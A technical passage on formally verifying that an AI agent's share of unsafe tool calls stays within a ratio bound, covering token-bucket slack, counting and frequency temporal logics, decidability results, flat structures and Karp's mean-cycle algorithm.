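A slack below 1 − p forbids all unsafe states, because a single unsafe state is itself a stretch of length one. If p = 1/b, a slack of exactly 1 − p makes the ratio bound equivalent to a gap bound of b steps. For example, a 5% ratio with slack 0.95 requires at least 20 steps from one unsafe state to the next. A larger slack c allows up to c/(1 − p) unsafe states in a row, rounded down, which is ten when p = 5% and c = 10.

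### Slack as a rate limit

Web services often limit requests with a *token bucket*. Each request uses tokens, the bucket refills at a steady rate, and any tokens that don't fit are lost. A ratio with slack works the same way. For p = 1/3 and c = 2/3, the bucket holds two tokens. An unsafe state removes two, and any other state adds one unless the bucket is full. The four-state agent empties the bucket at s2, then gets one token back at s3 and another at s0, which is enough for the next unsafe call.

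An agent framework could enforce the bound by refusing an unsafe call when the bucket holds too few tokens, provided it can recognise the call as unsafe before running it. A permission graph that includes such a bucket satisfies the bound even if nothing else limits unsafe calls.

The bucket also makes the bound easy to check with nuXmv. In these lines, which go into the earlier model, *bal* is the number of tokens missing from the bucket:

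```
VAR
  bal : 0..3;
ASSIGN
  init(bal) := 0;
  next(bal) := case
    u & bal > 1 : 3;
    u : bal + 2;
    bal > 0 : bal - 1;
    TRUE : 0;
  esac;

INVARSPEC bal <= 2;
```

The check works on any model because the bucket has a fixed size, so a finite automaton can track it. A finite automaton can't track the balance for a prefix ratio without slack, because a long safe stretch can lower that balance without limit.

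For a given model, however, the exact balance no longer matters once it is low enough. If the model has no positive cycle, no stretch of a run can raise the balance by more than the number of unsafe states times b − a. A counter can therefore stop falling at the negative of that amount without causing a false alarm. For the four-state agent and p = 1/2, the counter only needs the values −1, 0 and 1. This lower limit depends on the model, so the result doesn't contradict the proof that no single CTL formula works for all models.

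### Reaching a goal within the bound

So far we have required the bound to hold on all runs. A designer may also want to know whether some run completes the agent's task without breaking the bound at any point. Suppose the four-state agent's task requires one unsafe call, and p is 1/5. We can reverse the sign of the balance and treat it as credit that must never drop below zero. Each safe state adds 1 and each unsafe state subtracts 4. After one safe call the agent is back at planning with a credit of 3, which is too little for the unsafe call. After two safe calls it has 5 and can make the unsafe call.

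Graphs with a counter of this kind are one-dimensional *vector addition systems with states* (VASS). *Coverability in 1-VASS with Disequality Tests* (2019) shows that deciding whether a run can reach a given state with at least a given credit is in NC², a class within P of problems that parallel computers can solve especially fast. The problem is PSPACE-hard with two binary counters, such as those for checking two ratio bounds at once, according to *Coverability in 2-VASS with One Unary Counter is in NP* (2023).

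### Coefficients of 1 and −1

Finding the heaviest path is enough to check one ratio bound, but a specification may nest such constraints inside larger formulas or require an exact balance. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that model checking is still P-complete if every constraint is a single sum of counts with coefficients 1 and −1. For example, AG_[#u − #review ≥ 2] ⊥ allows at most one unreviewed unsafe call at any time, and the four-state agent satisfies it. If we add a transition from s2 to s0 that skips the review, each pass through the loop s0 s2 adds 1 to the difference, so the formula fails however high we set the limit.

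A ratio of 1/2 also has this form, since its balance is #u − #¬u. For p = 1/3, the balance is 2·#u − #¬u, or #u + #u − #¬u, so a state can change the balance by more than 1, as s2 does here.

The algorithm therefore splits each state into a chain in which every transition has weight −1, 0 or 1. The chain for s2 contains two transitions of weight 1, and the chain for each other state contains one transition of weight −1. The four-state agent becomes a graph with 13 states. The original states get an extra label, *ok*, and the algorithm evaluates the rest of the formula only at those states, so the added states can't affect the result. The graph grows by a factor that depends on the number of terms in the constraint.

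What happens next depends on the path quantifier and the comparison:

- **E with ≤ or ≥:** The algorithm computes the lightest or heaviest path between each pair of states, taking into account cycles that the run can repeat. Finding such a path that visits no state twice would be NP-complete, but a run may repeat states.
- **E with =:** The algorithm first finds all pairs of states linked by a path of weight zero. Such a path may consist of zero-weight transitions, of shorter zero-weight paths joined together, or of a zero-weight path between a step up and a step down. The search adds pairs until it finds no more. It then builds up larger weights by the halving method used for exact counts.
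- **A:** The algorithm looks for a run that violates the formula. If the required balance is exactly zero, it builds an ordinary graph with three copies of each state, for balances at, above and below zero. Within the first copy, one transition leads from a moment at which the balance is zero to the next such moment. A plain CTL formula on this graph then decides the question. Other balances and comparisons need small changes.

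The last two cases require the small weights, because a balance that changes by at most 1 at a time can't go from below the target to above it without hitting it exactly.

### Frequency CTL

Decker and colleagues add a ratio to the "until" operator. In their *frequency CTL* (fCTL), φ U^r ψ holds if ψ is true now, or if ψ is true at some later position and φ is true in at least a share r of the positions before it. Each such "until" follows a path quantifier, A or E.

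The formula can hold even if the share is too low the first time ψ is true, as long as the share is high enough at a later point where ψ is true. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2020) illustrates this with the formula a U^(1/2) b on the sequence c b a a b b, followed by c forever. Before the three positions with b, the share of a is 0/1, 2/4 and 2/5. The second share meets the 1/2 threshold, so the formula holds. The paper's logic, fLTL, uses the same operator without path quantifiers, which makes model checking undecidable.

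To limit unsafe states in fCTL, we negate the until operator. ¬E u U^(3/5) review means that whenever the agent enters a review, fewer than 3/5 of the states before it were unsafe. In the four-state agent, the unsafe share peaks right after an unsafe call, when a review begins, so bounding the share at reviews bounds it at every point of the run. The formula holds from s0, but it fails with 1/2 in place of 3/5, because s0 s2 reaches exactly 1/2 and the share must stay below the bound. Replacing "review" with ⊤ doesn't work, because ⊤ is true immediately, so E u U^r ⊤ always holds.

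Decker and colleagues check fCTL with an extension of the CTL labelling algorithm. For φ U^r ψ with r = n/m, the algorithm adds a counter to the graph. Every state subtracts n from the counter, and a state that satisfies φ also adds m. The share of states satisfying φ is at least r whenever the counter is at least zero.

- For E φ U^r ψ, the algorithm adds a final state that a run can enter only from a ψ state with the counter at zero or above. The formula holds if a run can reach the final state.
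- For A φ U^r ψ, it allows a run to enter a ψ state only while the counter is negative. Any infinite run that remains is a counterexample, because ψ never arrives on it with a high enough share. The formula holds if there is no such run.

If ψ is already true in the starting state, both formulas hold without this search.

At s2, the formula A ¬u U^(3/5) plan requires every run from an unsafe call to return to planning at a moment when at least 3/5 of the states since the call, including the call itself, were safe. An unsafe state changes the counter by −3 and a safe one by +2. After s2 and s3 the counter is −1, so the run may enter s0, which brings the counter to 1. If the agent then makes a safe call, the counter reaches 3. If it makes an unsafe call instead, the counter is 0 after the review. In both cases the run can't enter s0 again, so no infinite run remains and the formula holds at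 s2.

With 2/3 in place of 3/5, an unsafe state changes the counter by −2 and a safe one by +1. After s2 and s3 the counter is again −1. Another pass through s0, s2 and s3 returns it to −1, so the run can repeat this loop forever and the formula fails.

The counter has no upper or lower limit, so Decker and colleagues store it on a stack. Five plus symbols represent 5, and five minus symbols represent −5. The top symbol shows the sign, which is all the guards check. The result is a Büchi *pushdown system*, a finite graph with a stack. A known algorithm decides in polynomial time whether such a system has a run that visits a given set of states infinitely often.

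However, changing the counter by 1,000 takes 1,000 stack operations, so the system can be exponentially large if the formula's numbers are written in binary. Model checking fCTL is therefore in EXPTIME, but it is in P if the numbers are written in unary or the formula is fixed. Decker and colleagues don't prove that the exponential time is necessary. It isn't necessary for formulas that begin with E, because we can look for the heaviest path to a ψ state instead of using a stack. The exponential growth hardly matters for realistic ratios, since a percentage with one decimal place has a denominator of at most 1,000.

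### Arbitrary coefficients

CCTL with any integer coefficients includes fCTL. For instance, φ U^(a/b) ψ is equivalent to ⊤ U_[b·#φ − a·#⊤ ≥ 0] ψ. Model checking for this larger logic is Δ₂ᵖ-hard, because it is already Δ₂ᵖ-hard with large positive coefficients. Laroussinie and colleagues left an upper bound to future work, but their result for coefficients 1 and −1 implies that model checking is in EXPTIME, because expanding each coefficient into repeated terms, such as 1,000·#u into a sum of 1,000 terms, makes the formula at most exponentially longer.

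| Specification | Numbers | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio bound, with or without slack | binary | polynomial time |
| CCTL, one sum with coefficients 1 and −1 | binary constants | P-complete |
| fCTL | unary, or a fixed formula | in P |
| fCTL | binary | in EXPTIME |
| CCTL, one sum with any integer coefficients | binary | Δ₂ᵖ-hard, in EXPTIME |

The known hardness comes from exact totals, where large coefficients can encode subset-sum. Deciding a single question of this type, such as whether some run reaches planning with a balance of exactly zero, is in NP. *Reachability in VASS Extended with Integer Counters* (2026) explains that this follows from integer linear programming, and proves that it remains true with one additional counter that may never drop below zero. A ratio bound needs only an inequality, so the gap between Δ₂ᵖ and EXPTIME doesn't affect it.

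All these results allow only one sum per constraint. If a constraint may combine several ratios with "and" or "or", model checking becomes undecidable.

### Conditional ratios

Bounding a conditional ratio, such as the unsafe share of the tool calls, requires only different weights. With the label "call" on s1 and s2, "at most a fraction a/b of the tool calls are unsafe" becomes AG_[b·#u − a·#call ≥ 1] ⊥. An unsafe call adds b − a to the balance, a safe call subtracts a, and every other state, including idle ones, has weight zero. The balance is zero before the first call, so the bound holds there without a special rule for division by zero.

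On the four-state agent, the loop s0 s2 s3 contains one unsafe call and no safe ones. Its weight is b − a, which is positive for every ratio below 1, so the bound fails however large the slack. Suppose the framework forces three safe calls after each review. Every cycle with an unsafe call then contains at least three safe ones, and for a ratio of 1/4 its weight is at most 3 − 3 = 0. The bound still needs a slack of 3/4 because the agent's first call may be unsafe, making the share 100% at that point.

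The same method works for ratios above 1, such as an average of at most two unsafe states per completed task. If each completed task passes through one state labelled "done", the constraint puts an upper bound on #u − 2·#done. This bound also needs slack, because a task's unsafe states occur before it is completed. Boker and colleagues describe a similar extension of their logic, which can limit the average waiting time between a request and a grant.

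## Recognising a bound that no algorithm can check

The checks for a ratio track one balance along a run, but some specifications need two. Suppose an agent makes payments and deletes files, and people review both afterwards, so there is one backlog of unreviewed payments and another of unreviewed deletions. The agent may close the accounts only when no payment is waiting for review, and overwrite the backup only when no deletion is. Can it keep working forever without breaking these rules?

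This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every agent graph. The answer is still easy to find for many individual graphs, but a designer who writes this kind of specification can't rely on any tool to give an answer, however long it runs.

### Two-counter machines

A *two-counter machine* is a program with two variables, C and D, which hold whole numbers from zero upwards. It has three kinds of instruction:

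- Add 1 to a counter and go to a given instruction.
- If a counter is zero, go to one instruction. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to another.
- Halt.

These machines can carry out any computation if the data is suitably encoded, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

Laroussinie and colleagues use this fact to prove that model checking is undecidable for CCTL if a constraint may combine several differences with "and" and "or". They turn each machine into a Kripke structure and give a formula that holds on it exactly when the machine runs forever. A model checker for such formulas could decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

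The structure has a state q for each instruction, and further states for each test:

| Instruction | States | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to C | q | incC |
| Test C | q, followed by either r or s and t | decC on r, testC on s, doneC on t |
| Halt | q, with a transition to itself | halt |

The counter D has its own set of labels. The structure doesn't store the value of either counter, so both branches are available at every test. State r represents a counter that was positive and has just gone down by 1, while s and t represent a counter that was zero. A run can take the wrong branch, and the formula has to exclude the runs that do.

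The value of C after any prefix is #incC − #decC. The formula is EG_[K] ⊥, which means that on some run no prefix meets the constraint K. A prefix meets K in any of these cases:

- #halt ≥ 1: the machine has halted.
- #incC − #decC < 0: the run has subtracted 1 from zero.
- #incC − #decC > 0 and #testC − #doneC > 0: the run has treated C as zero when it was positive.
- Either of the last two conditions holds for D.

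The difference #testC − #doneC shows when a zero test is taking place. It is 1 on a prefix that ends in s and 0 on all others, because t always follows s.

Here is a machine with three instructions. The first adds 1 to C. The second jumps to the third if C is zero, and otherwise subtracts 1 and repeats itself. The third halts. The table shows the run that takes the correct branch each time.

| Prefix ends in | q1 | q2 | r | q2 | s | t | q3 |
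|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #incC − #decC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| #testC − #doneC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets K | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes, halted |

The run q1 q2 s, which goes to s too early, meets K because both differences are 1. A run that visits r twice meets K because the value of C falls to −1. Every run therefore meets K eventually, so EG_[K] ⊥ fails, which is correct because the machine halts. If the second instruction went back to the first when C is zero, the machine would run forever and the formula would hold.

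K contains only the numbers 0 and 1, and it is the same for every machine. Small constants and short formulas therefore don't make the bound checkable, though they do help in the cases where the difficulty came from large numbers written in binary.

The agent with two backlogs is in effect a two-counter machine. Each payment adds 1 to a counter, each payment review subtracts 1, and closing the accounts is a zero test. The question is undecidable because there are two balances, neither has an upper limit, both belong to the same run, and some steps require a balance to be exactly zero. If any one of these conditions is missing, an algorithm exists. With a single backlog, for example, a pushdown system can store the balance on its stack, as in the check for frequency CTL.

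### Combinations that stay decidable

Suppose every run must satisfy two bounds, such as at most 5% unsafe states and at most 20% failed calls. Every run satisfies both exactly when every run satisfies the first and every run satisfies the second, so the checker can run the heaviest-path algorithm once for each bound.

More generally, a requirement that all runs must meet at every point is decidable even if it combines several balances with "and", "or" and "not". One example is "at every point, either at most 5% of the states so far were unsafe or there have been as many reviews as unsafe calls". The four-state agent violates this on the prefix s0 s2. A violation is always a finite path, and the checker only has to test the balances once, at the end of that path. As with combined constraints without subtraction, the certificate can list how often the path uses each transition. This list determines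 every count and so every difference. Finding suitable numbers is an integer linear programming problem, which is in NP.

Boker and colleagues found a similar boundary for their logic of sums and averages, which becomes undecidable when EG or EU is added. With those operators, a formula can require a condition on the balances to hold throughout one run, as EG_[K] ⊥ does.

Even then, the problem is decidable if every balance has only a lower limit. Suppose the four-state agent's unsafe calls are the ones that earn money. The designer wants to know whether some run keeps the unsafe share at or below 1/5 at every point and still makes an unsafe call in at least one state in ten, with some allowance at the start. Two credits express this, and neither may drop below zero:

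- The first starts at 0. It gains 1 for each safe state and loses 4 for each unsafe one.
- The second starts at 10. It loses 1 for each safe state and gains 9 for each unsafe one.

| State | s0 | s1 | s0 | s1 | s0 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Second credit | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |

After these seven steps the agent is about to enter s0 again, with credits of 2 and 13 instead of 0 and 10, so it can repeat the same steps forever.

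A graph with several credits like these is a vector addition system with states, the model used earlier for a single credit. The question is whether the system has an infinite run. By Dickson's lemma, a standard result about infinite sequences of lists of natural numbers, every infinite run visits some state twice with every credit at least as high the second time as the first. Conversely, a run with two such visits can repeat the stretch between them forever.

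An algorithm can therefore explore all runs step by step. It drops a run when a credit becomes negative, and it answers "yes" when it finds a repetition of this kind. If there is no infinite run, the exploration ends after finitely many steps and the algorithm answers "no". In the worst case, even the best algorithms for this problem need exponential memory.

The argument works because extra credit never prevents a step. A zero test breaks it, since an agent that passes the test with a credit of 0 fails it with a credit of 2. An upper limit that applies at *every* point can still be checked, because a balance with both a lower and an upper limit has only finitely many possible values.

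### Percentages in linear time

Linear-time logics have no path quantifiers, so all parts of a formula describe the same run. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) gives decision procedures for LTL with counting constraints, and the problems become undecidable only with more expressive constraints.

Frequency LTL (fLTL) is one of the logics whose bounds no algorithm can check in general. Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012) designed it in *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic* for requirements such as meeting at least 95% of deadlines. It has the same operator φ U^r ψ as frequency CTL, but no path quantifiers.

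Two such requirements can force two counts to be equal. Suppose a run consists of some number of a's, then a single i, then some number of b's, and then "end". Consider the formula

(a ∨ i) U^(1/2) end ∧ b U^(1/2) end.

At least half of the positions before "end" must be a or i, and at least half must be b. No position is both, so each group makes up exactly half. For example, two a's and the i must be followed by three b's. If the number of a's is a counter's old value and the number of b's is its new value, the i adds 1. A formula that chains such blocks can describe the whole computation of a two-counter machine, and is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts.

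Paul Gastin pointed out an error in the original proof, and Bollig and colleagues corrected it in a 2020 erratum. Such a proof has to allow for U^r stopping at any later occurrence of its target. If "end" occurred many times, the two halves of the formula above could stop at different places, and the counts wouldn't have to match. The corrected formulas count up to either a symbol that occurs only once or the last occurrence of a symbol, so both halves stop at the same place. The proof then works backwards from the end of the computation.

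The theorem is about satisfiability, but for linear-time logics it also applies to model checking. In a graph that has a state for every combination of labels and a transition from every state to every state, every sequence of labels occurs on some run. Deciding whether some run of this graph satisfies a formula is therefore the same as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

Satisfiability and model checking are undecidable even for a much smaller logic, which Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020) study over finite runs in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*. Its only temporal operators are the ordinary operator F and a new one, PM, where PM φ means that φ held in at least half of the earlier positions.

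The proof first defines Half φ as PM φ ∧ PM ¬φ, so φ held in exactly half of the earlier positions. Then it recovers some of what "next" can do. Take the formula G(white ↔ Half white):

1. Position 0 has no earlier positions. Half of zero is zero, so the position must be white.
2. Position 1 has one earlier position, and exactly half of one position is impossible. Position 1 can't be white.
3. Position 2 has two earlier positions, one of them white, so it must be white.

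The pattern continues, so white and non-white positions alternate. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn use the alternation to copy labels from each white position to the next position, so a formula can encode a machine's move from one step to the next. They express the zero tests as checks that two counts are equal. The result also holds if an operator for "this label is among the most frequent so far" replaces PM.

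Some formulas in an undecidable logic are still easy to check. For example, G PM ¬u means that at every point, at least half of the earlier states were safe. This is a prefix-ratio bound of 1/2, which the heaviest-path algorithm checks in polynomial time.

In *Averaging in LTL*, Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel (2014) replace "true" and "false" with a value that measures how far a run satisfies a formula on average. They prove that no algorithm can compute this value in general, or even approximate it. They find this surprising, partly because LTL with constraints on long-run averages is decidable.

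### Why frequency CTL is decidable

In frequency CTL (fCTL), each "until" has its own path quantifier, so the formula that forced the two counts to be equal becomes

E (a ∨ i) U^(1/2) end ∧ E b U^(1/2) end.

One run can satisfy the first half of the formula while a different run satisfies the second. The first run might have 100 a's and one b, and the second might have one a and 100 b's, so the formula doesn't force the two counts to be equal on any run.

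This also explains why the labelling algorithm of Decker and colleagues needs only one counter at a time. It labels each state with whether the first half holds, discards the counter and starts again with the second half. In fLTL, the two counts belong to the same run, so an algorithm would have to keep both at once. A formula that begins with G can even start a new count at every position.

CCTL with a single sum in each constraint is decidable for the same reason, since each path quantifier starts counting from zero. Laroussinie and colleagues show that model checking is undecidable for the variants in which counts carry over and constraints allow subtraction.

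### Checking the specification itself

Before checking an agent, a designer may want to know whether a specification contradicts itself. Suppose the specification requires a prefix ratio of at most 5% on all runs, and also requires the agent to make a payment, which counts as unsafe, within its first ten steps. No agent can satisfy both requirements, because the 5% limit forbids unsafe states in the first 19 positions.

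No algorithm can find every such contradiction, even if each constraint contains only one difference with coefficients 1 and −1.

| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| CCTL, one sum with coefficients 1 and −1 | P-complete | undecidable |
| CCTL, combined sums with coefficients 1 and −1 | undecidable | undecidable |
| fLTL | undecidable | undecidable |

In the proof for the first row, Laroussinie and colleagues write the machine's program into the formula, with one AG condition for each instruction. Two more conditions make sure that the model handles C correctly, where zeroC labels a successful zero test:

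- AG_[#incC − #decC > 0] ¬zeroC: no zero test succeeds while C is positive.
- AG_[#incC = #decC] ¬decC: nothing subtracts from C while it is zero.

There are two similar conditions for D. A final condition, AF halt, requires the machine to halt. The conditions are separate, but they all begin with A, so every run of the model must satisfy all of them. Every run therefore carries out the machine's computation correctly, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts.

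This method doesn't work for model checking, because the model is already given. The structure built from a machine contains runs that take wrong branches, and these would violate the conditions that begin with A. Replacing A with E doesn't help, because each condition could then hold on a different run.

A program can still confirm satisfiability by trying all models with one state, then all models with two, and so on. If the specification has a finite model, the program eventually finds it, but if the specification contradicts itself, the search may never end. Checking an existing agent still takes polynomial time.

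### Limiting the counters

The simplest way to make an undecidable specification decidable is to limit the balances. If at most ten payments and ten deletions can await review, the two balances have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations. The model becomes at most 121 times as large, and an ordinary model checker can handle it. Two balances with a thousand values each would multiply the model's size by up to a million.

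If the agent's framework enforces the limit by blocking an eleventh unreviewed payment, the model is exact. If the limit exists only in the model, the model leaves out runs with longer backlogs, so it under-approximates the agent and can miss violations.

Replacing ratios with windows also keeps the memory finite, and a specification can combine any number of windows. However, a window also rejects agents that meet the ratio but enter too many unsafe states in quick succession. For backlogs, a deadline on each review similarly keeps the memory finite, because it limits how many reviews can be waiting at once.

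### Flat structures

Another option is to restrict the model to a *flat* structure, in which each state lies on at most one simple loop. The four-state agent isn't flat, because s0 lies on two loops, s0 s1 and s0 s2 s3. It would be flat if it made only safe calls during a trial period and then switched permanently to a separate copy of the unsafe loop.

A run of a flat structure can't return to a loop after leaving it, so the run is fully described by the loops it uses, their order and how many times it repeats each one. Decker and colleagues show that this makes several problems decidable for flat structures that are undecidable in general.

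| Logic | Any Kripke structure | Flat structures |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | P | P |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
| fCTL | in EXPTIME | in EXPTIME |
| fLTL | undecidable | in NEXPTIME |
| fCTL* | undecidable | in EXPSPACE |
| LTL, CTL or CTL* with counts from any marked position | undecidable | decidable, complexity unknown |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory.

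The method for fLTL guesses a plan for the run as a sequence of paths and loops. It labels each state in the plan with the parts of the formula that should hold there, then checks the labels. Each pass through a given loop changes the balance by the same amount, so the truth of a formula changes in a regular way as the run repeats the loop. In one of the paper's examples, a run goes through a two-state loop ten times. The formula holds at neither state in the first five passes, at one state in the next two, and at both in the last three. A few separately labelled copies of the loop are enough to represent all ten passes.

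For the logics in the last row, Decker and colleagues translate the problem into *Presburger arithmetic*, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication of variables. They also need a quantifier that counts how many numbers satisfy a condition. The extended arithmetic is decidable, but its complexity is unknown.

### Searching flat parts of a larger model

Few agents are flat, because most return to a planning state where they can choose between several actions. *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic* (Decker and Pirogov, 2019) instead searches the flat parts of any model. The user chooses a depth n, which limits the total length of the paths and loops in a plan. Each loop counts once towards that length and can repeat any number of times.

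Suppose we want to know whether the four-state agent's unsafe share can reach 30% after at least 1,000 safe calls. One plan repeats the loop s0 s1 k times and then repeats the loop s0 s2 s3. Its depth is only 5. After m passes through the second loop, m of the 2k + 3m states so far are unsafe. The search then becomes a problem about whole numbers:

- k ≥ 1,000
- 10m ≥ 3(2k + 3m), which simplifies to m ≥ 6k

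One solution, k = 1,000 and m = 6,000, gives a run that reaches 30% after 20,000 states. Ordinary bounded model checking unrolls the model one step at a time, so it would need 20,000 steps to find this run.

Decker and Pirogov's tool translates the whole search into a formula whose size grows linearly with the depth, then passes it to the solver z3. They evaluated a prototype on problems from the RERS Challenge, a competition for verification tools. The tool can also handle models with their own counters, which the original work on flat structures didn't cover.

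The method finds violations but can't prove in general that there are none. At depth 50, a plan for the four-state agent has room for about ten phases of safe calls and ten of unsafe ones. No plan of any depth can represent a run that switches between the two loops forever, making each phase longer than the last. If the model is flat, however, the tool only has to search up to a certain depth.

### Restricting the formula

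Bollig and colleagues identify a fragment of fLTL whose satisfiability can be decided by integer linear programming. In this fragment, a frequency "until" may not be negated or appear on the left side of another "until". The fragment can still express properties that LTL cannot, such as requiring some number of planning steps followed by equally many calls and equally many reviews, without fixing the number in advance.

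The ban on negation also rules out G in front of a percentage, because G f is short for ¬F ¬f. The fragment therefore can't require a share to stay below 5% at every point, but it can describe a violation. The formula u U^(1/20) done holds on a run if at least 5% of the states before some "done" state were unsafe. We can combine this formula with an LTL description of the agent's graph and ask whether the result is satisfiable. If it isn't, the share is below 5% whenever the agent reaches a "done" state after the start. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also obtain a decidable logic by restricting negation, and theirs includes all of LTL on finite runs.

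Discounting keeps the whole of LTL decidable. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) gives a formula a lower value the longer the run takes to satisfy it. With exponential discounting, deciding whether this value reaches a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, as for ordinary LTL. But the value depends on how soon something happens, and the logic doesn't add up repeated events, so it can't replace a limit on how often unsafe states occur. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some problems undecidable again.

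A different model can also help: some frequency properties are decidable on Markov chains.

### A diagnostic list

These questions separate the decidable specifications from the risky ones:

1. **Is the question about an agent or about the specification itself?** Deciding whether a CCTL specification contradicts itself is undecidable as soon as constraints may subtract one count from another. The remaining questions are about checking an agent.
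2. **Does any constraint compare two counts that can both grow without limit?** If not, as with count, gap and window bounds, the check is decidable.
3. **Must all runs meet the bound at every point, with all counts starting at the same place?** Then the check is decidable, however many balances the bound combines.
4. **Does each path quantifier have its own single balance, which starts from zero?** Then the check is decidable, as in fCTL and in CCTL with one sum per constraint.
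5. **Must one run respect several balances all the way along?** The check is decidable if each balance has only a lower limit, although it may need exponential memory. It is undecidable in general if some steps also require a balance to be exactly zero.
6. **Does a linear-time formula negate or nest its percentages?** Then it belongs to an undecidable logic, and the designer should look for an equivalent bound that one of the earlier questions covers.

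## Checking the long-run frequency

Adding a percentage bound that must hold at every point of a run makes LTL undecidable. If the bound applies only to the infinite run as a whole, LTL remains decidable, and a single bound of this kind is easy to check. The drawback is that no finite part of the run affects the result.

### Upper and lower limits

If every unsafe state is assigned the number 1 and every other state 0, a run's long-run frequency of unsafe states is its *mean payoff*. This is the limit, as n grows, of the average of the first n numbers along the run. Other numbers work too, such as 5 for a severe violation and 1 for a minor one.

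As noted earlier, the average need not settle. Suppose the four-state agent alternates between phases of the unsafe loop s0 s2 s3 and phases of the safe loop s0 s1, and each phase has twice as many states as the one before:

| Phase | Loop | States so far | Unsafe so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe, 2 passes | 6 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 2 | safe, 6 passes | 18 | 2 | 11.1% |
| 3 | unsafe, 8 passes | 42 | 10 | 23.8% |
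| 4 | safe, 24 passes | 90 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 5 | unsafe, 32 passes | 186 | 42 | 22.6% |
| 6 | safe, 96 passes | 378 | 42 | 11.1% |

The share keeps falling to 1/9 and rising to just above 2/9, so its *lower limit* is 1/9 and its *upper limit* is 2/9. Boker and colleagues write these as LimInfAvg(u) and LimSupAvg(u). A safety bound should normally use the upper limit, because LimInfAvg(u) ≤ p only requires the share to keep returning to about p.

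Some logics have only one of the two limits. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) uses lower limits and only allows conditions of the form "at least q". To put an upper bound on the frequency of unsafe states in such a logic, we give those states a payoff of −1 instead of 1 and require the lower limit of the average payoff to be at least −p.

### The worst cycle

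For a finite model and a bound p, these three statements are equivalent:

1. Every run has an upper long-run frequency of at most p.
2. In every reachable cycle, at most a share p of the states are unsafe.
3. There is a slack c such that any n consecutive states on any run include at most pn + c unsafe ones.

Statement 1 implies statement 2 because a run can go to any reachable cycle and repeat it forever. The run's long-run frequency of unsafe states then equals their share of the cycle.

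Statement 2 implies statement 3 by the earlier argument that splits a stretch into cycles and a leftover path. If the model has m unsafe states, the leftover path exceeds its allowance by at most (1 − p)m, so we can take c = (1 − p)m.

Statement 3 implies statement 1 because the share in the first n states is at most p + c/n, which approaches p.

The four-state agent has one unsafe state, so for p = 1/3 the formula gives c = 2/3, the slack found earlier.

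The worst long-run frequency is therefore the largest share of unsafe states in any reachable cycle. If a run repeats that cycle forever, its share of unsafe states converges to this value, so a bound on *all* runs of a finite model holds for the upper limit exactly when it holds for the lower limit.

### Karp's algorithm

A graph can have exponentially many cycles, so a program can't examine them one by one. Karp (1978) found a formula for the smallest cycle mean that avoids this. A cycle's mean is its total weight divided by its length. Dasdan and Gupta point out that Karp's algorithm also works for the largest cycle mean.

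We first move the weights from states to transitions, so that every transition out of an unsafe state has weight 1 and every other transition has weight 0. For a strongly connected graph with n states, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Choose a starting state. For each k from 0 to n and each state v, compute D_k(v), the largest weight of any path from the start to v with exactly k transitions. Each row follows from the previous one in a single pass over the transitions.
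2. For each v that a path of n transitions can reach, compute (D_n(v) − D_k(v)) / (n − k) for every k below n for which D_k(v) exists, and keep the smallest result.
3. Take the largest of these numbers. It is the largest cycle mean.

Here is the calculation for the four-state agent, starting from s0. A dash means that no path of that length exists.

| | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
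| k = 1 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| k = 2 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| k = 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| k = 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest quotient | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

For s1, the quotients are (1 − 0)/3 for k = 1 and (1 − 0)/1 for k = 3, and the smaller is 1/3. The largest number in the bottom row is also 1/3, the expected answer.

We can also use the table to find the cycle. The value for s1 comes from k = 1, and the heaviest path to s1 with four transitions is s0 s2 s3 s0 s1. This path contains the cycle s0 s2 s3, which has length 4 − 1 = 3. To recover such paths, *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) records the predecessor of each state at each length and traces the path backwards.

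To see why the formula works, we can subtract the largest cycle mean from every weight. This lowers both sides by the same amount, so we can assume that the largest cycle mean is 0. No cycle then has positive weight, so for every v some heaviest path to v has fewer than n transitions. D_n(v) can't exceed the weight of that path, so the smallest quotient is at most 0. It is exactly 0 if a path with n transitions is also a heaviest path to v.

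Such a v always exists. We can extend a heaviest path to a state on a cycle of weight 0 by going round the cycle until the path has at least n transitions. The result is still a heaviest path to its final state, and every initial part of it is a heaviest path to its own final state, so the state reached after n transitions is a suitable v.

If the graph isn't strongly connected, the program handles each reachable component separately and takes the largest result. The running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions, as it does for Bellman–Ford. A full table for a million states would have a trillion entries, but a program can compute the rows twice instead of storing them. On the first pass it keeps only the last row, and on the second it updates the smallest quotients.

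Bringmann, Cassis and Fischer (2023) report in *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* that no algorithm faster than Karp's was known whose running time doesn't depend on the size of the weights. The running time of their randomised algorithm is nearly proportional to the size of the graph and grows only logarithmically with the size of the weights. For a million states and two million transitions, its formula gives about 50 billion steps, compared with two trillion for Karp's, if we ignore constant factors.

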